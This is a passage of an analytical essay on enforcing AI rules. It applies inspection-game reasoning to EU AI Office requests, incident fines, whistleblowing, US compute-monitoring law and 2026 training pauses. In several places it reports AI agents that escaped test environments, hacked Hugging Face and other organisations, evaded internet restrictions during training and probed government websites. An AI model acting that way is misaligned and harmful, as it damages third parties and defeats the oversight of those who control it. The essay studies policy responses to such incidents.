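Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to request technical documents from providers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models, demand corrections and issue fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of binding information requests sent before the end of that month. One set covered the safety and security of models, independent evaluation and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a summary of their training content nor joined informal talks about compliance.

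The Commission then turned to incidents from the summer. In mid-July, an agent running on two OpenAI models left its test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. At the end of the month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations' systems during tests (both incidents are covered in Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations*). The Commission asked both companies about the incidents in October, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that it sent more questions on 6 November, including how many incidents had happened and which of them were in Europe (ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026). The replies arrived on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's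 *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*.

Bloomberg's unnamed sources expect formal proceedings against both companies in December or January. The Commission confirms only that it has requested information and is assessing the replies. It has not penalized either company.

The American record is shorter, since only California's law is in force so far. Virkkunen told ECO that several American states were also investigating.

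A compute threshold triggers only some of the European and American duties:

| Trigger | Main duties |
|---|---|
| Providing any general-purpose model in the EU | technical documents, a copyright policy, a summary of training content |
| More than 10^25 FLOP in the EU | notifying the Commission, reducing systemic risks, reporting serious incidents |
| Capability, if the Commission designates a model | the same systemic-risk duties |
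| More than 10^26 operations in the three states | transparency and incident reports |
| More than 10^26 operations and high revenue in the three states | published safety frameworks; a disclosure statement in New York; audits in Illinois |

The capability trigger may become more important as AI agents become more common. The European Commission says in preliminary guidance that a model's autonomy or tool use can be decisive in designating it as a systemic risk.

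The AI Office's requests to more than 30 companies were about duties that apply even to models far below the compute threshold. Its questions to OpenAI and Anthropic were about what their models did. In both cases, the office already knew which developers to ask. The inspection game models an authority that doesn't know whether a training run exists, and nothing in the public record yet tests that part of the theory.

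### Letters, leaks and lawsuits

In the games, the regulator either inspects or does nothing. The AI Office can take several steps between those two extremes. It may start with a "structured dialogue" before it requests information, according to the summary on the European Commission's *Article 91* page. It then makes a formal request, with a deadline and a warning of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. If the answers aren't sufficient, the office can conduct its own evaluation of the model, according to Mondaq.

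A letter takes little effort to send, and a developer with a hidden run must then admit the run or lie about it. But the letter also warns the developer that the regulator is interested. If the warning gives the developer time to delete records and cuts the detection probability from 80 to 50 per cent, the inspection rate needed for deterrence in the running example rises from 25 to 40 per cent.

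The steps also take time. More than four months passed between the attack on Hugging Face and the companies' November replies, and the Commission had still not opened formal proceedings. The training run in the earlier examples would have finished by then. The AI Office might move faster if it suspected a run in progress, but this record gives little support for the basic game's assumption that an inspection always comes in time.

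The Commission has also had trouble getting access to models. In May, before its enforcement powers began, OpenAI offered it access to a new model, but four or five meetings with Anthropic about its Mythos model had produced no agreement, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. The Commission can now demand an evaluation, but in September it was still building its own secure test environments, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). Until those environments are ready, the legal right to inspect does little to raise the probability of detection.

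#### Violations that the developer doesn't know about

The games also assume that a developer knows whether it is breaking the rules. But Virkkunen said that companies were sometimes unaware of what their own agents were doing, and that the Commission had learned of some incidents from the press. In other cases, OpenAI and Anthropic briefed the Commission before their incidents became public, according to Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026).

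Fines for incidents can discourage a developer from monitoring its agents. Suppose a developer that doesn't watch its agents closely has a 10 per cent chance of a serious incident, and the regulator learns of one incident in five. If the fine is €300 million, the developer expects to lose €6 million. Careful monitoring halves the chance of an incident, but the developer then discovers every incident and has to report it, so its expected loss rises to €15 million. Monitoring makes financial sense only if the fine for a reported incident is reduced to less than €120 million, and it must be lower still to cover the cost of monitoring. A regulator that relies on self-reports therefore has good reason to be more lenient with companies that report their own incidents.

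Whistleblowers are another source of information that the basic game leaves out. The Commission has opened a confidential reporting tool for technology workers, and its officials can interview employees, according to Financial Express. If *w* is the chance that an insider reports a hidden run, and the regulator can prove every reported case, the deterrence condition becomes

[w + (1 − w)qd]F ≥ G.

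Suppose 100 people know about a run and each has an independent one in a thousand chance of reporting it. Then *w*, the chance that at least one of them reports it, is 9.5 per cent, and the necessary inspection rate falls from 25 to 14.5 per cent. If 230 people know, *w* is just over 20 per cent and no inspections are necessary. In practice, colleagues influence each other, so their decisions to report aren't independent, and a company planning to break the law would tell as few people as possible. But a frontier training run needs a lot of staff, and the calculation suggests that protecting informants could be worth as much as a sizeable inspection budget.

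#### Pressure from Washington

Fining an American company can also expose the EU to US retaliation. President Trump warned that the EU would pay "a very big price" after it announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different law, the Digital Markets Act (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). A Commission official told Soares that the AI Office intended to keep up a "constructive dialogue" with providers. Researchers and civil-society groups urged the office to use its powers early. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the groups, argued that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years.

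Her argument makes sense in the running example. Developers who expected no fine would always hide their runs, and the regulator would lose €25 million per run even if it inspected every one. With a credible fine and a binding inspection rate, it loses about €1.25 million per run. If fining the first violator made later threats credible, the Commission would recover even a political cost of €200 million after nine runs. But the trade-off is much worse for a government that expects retaliation after every fine, not just the first.

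#### Whether the law applies

Courts may have to decide whether the summer's incidents broke the AI Act. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that some legal experts say the Act covers only models already on the market, while a Commission official says it applies once a model escapes testing and affects the EU market. Bloomberg's sources suggest that the incidents could instead count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

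The dispute matters for hidden runs because developers train models before they sell them. If a court decided that duties begin only when a model reaches the market, the expected penalty for a secret run used only for internal research could be zero, however good the inspectors were. The game-theoretic models treat *F* as known to everyone, but lawyers in Europe don't yet agree on which conduct it applies to.

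### What an American inspector may look at

In *Compute Monitoring*, which she wrote as a law student, Lisa Lu argues that how far US constitutional law limits inspections of rented computing power depends on what the government asks a compute provider to hand over. No court has ruled on a compute-monitoring rule, so she bases her conclusions on comparisons with telephone records, email and scans for images of child abuse.

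Providers can probably report how much compute a customer bought and when the customer used it. In *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), the Supreme Court found no constitutional protection for the numbers a person dials, because the telephone company receives them in the ordinary course of business. Usage logs are similar. Reporting them probably doesn't violate the First Amendment either, since courts are lenient towards rules that require companies to disclose uncontroversial facts. A rule that made providers judge whether a customer's model could serve malicious purposes would face a stricter test, because that judgment is an opinion.

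Encrypted training data probably has much stronger protection. Amazon, Microsoft and Google all offer "confidential computing", which prevents even the provider from seeing the data while the chips process it. Lu argues that customers who use it can reasonably expect privacy, citing recent Supreme Court decisions that treat large stores of digital data differently from older kinds of records. The legal scholar Orin Kerr, however, compares encryption to writing in a foreign language, which doesn't create a right to privacy. Courts are also divided over whether customers give up their privacy by accepting a provider's terms of service.

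Forcing a provider to build a way around its own encryption could count as compelled speech under the First Amendment. This question came up in 2016, when the FBI demanded that Apple write software to unlock an attacker's iPhone, but the FBI got into the phone by other means before the courts settled the question. Lu thinks a general backdoor into cloud data would fail because it would expose far more data than the government needs, while malicious users could still add their own encryption.

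Her analysis shows a conflict between the rules that are safest in court and the rules that work in the games. The Fourth Amendment binds a private company only when it acts as the government's agent. In *United States v. Miller*, an appeals court held that Google was not an agent when it scanned customers' files for images of child abuse, because the law required Google to report what it found but not to look. A compute rule that required reporting but not looking would also be easier to defend. The Commerce Department's draft rule of January 2024 took this form, requiring providers to report certain foreign customers' training runs only when they knew about them. But a provider can escape such a duty by not looking, so the rule most likely to survive a lawsuit also gives providers the weakest incentive to monitor.

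Appeals courts disagree about whether officials need a warrant to open a file that software has flagged but no employee has checked. If courts applied the stricter view to compute, officials might need a warrant to examine the data behind a workload that a classifier had flagged as suspicious.

An inspector limited to usage records would know that a customer ran 30,000 chips for three months, but might not be able to tell whether the chips were training a model or serving users. If this raised the false-alarm rate from 5 to 20 per cent while detection stayed at 80 per cent, the inspection rate needed for deterrence would rise from 26.7 to 33.3 per cent, and an honest developer's expected loss would rise from €4 million to €20 million. Officials could use the records as grounds for a warrant, which would reduce false accusations but take more time. Lu also hopes chips will eventually be able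 to prove compliance without revealing anything else. Her argument concerns customers' data held by providers, and a developer that owns its data centre would raise different questions.

### Why did developers pause training?

In several of the race models, a developer always gains by pressing ahead. That assumption didn't hold in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their training without an order from any authority. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning and a longer hold on its largest planned run, which restarted on 28 August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports a pause of several weeks in its riskier training environments. In September, again without an order, OpenAI suspended further work on its most capable models, including training.

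Both companies gave safety as the reason. OpenAI said in September that it would resume only when it was confident in its additional safeguards, the Associated Press reported. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in an essay that safety research needed time to catch up, and that the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind backed the idea.

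OpenAI may have had less flattering reasons to pause. The agents had broken into other organisations' systems, and the victims could sue. Customers might leave a company that can't control its own models. Regulators were already asking questions, and a voluntary pause might persuade them not to impose a longer one. The Commission's first binding requests can't have caused the August pause, because they came after OpenAI announced it. But the company had known since the start of the month that the Commission could fine it.

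The pauses can't show which explanation is right. Suppose a two-week delay costs a developer €20 million, and another incident would cost it €300 million. Pausing is worthwhile if continuing carries more than a 6.7 per cent chance of an incident, or 3.3 per cent if rivals pause too and the delay costs only half as much. The decision is the same whether the €300 million represents damages, lost customers, new regulation or harm that the company's leaders want to avoid for its own sake.

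Evidence about incidents that stayed private would be more useful. A company worried about safety would pause after a private near miss, but one worried mainly about its reputation would have less reason to. The September pause looks a little like a safety decision, because the Press Trust of India traced it to an agent that got around internet restrictions during one of OpenAI's own training runs. But the Associated Press linked the pause to agents that had probed American government websites, and OpenAI may have expected either incident to become public.

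The race models can account for the pauses if the payoff from training depends on how well a developer controls its models. That payoff can be negative just after an incident and positive again once the developer has fixed its safeguards. A regulator can't learn much about hidden runs from the pauses, since both companies announced what they had stopped. A developer might be most tempted to hide a run after a pause, when it has weeks of lost time to make up.
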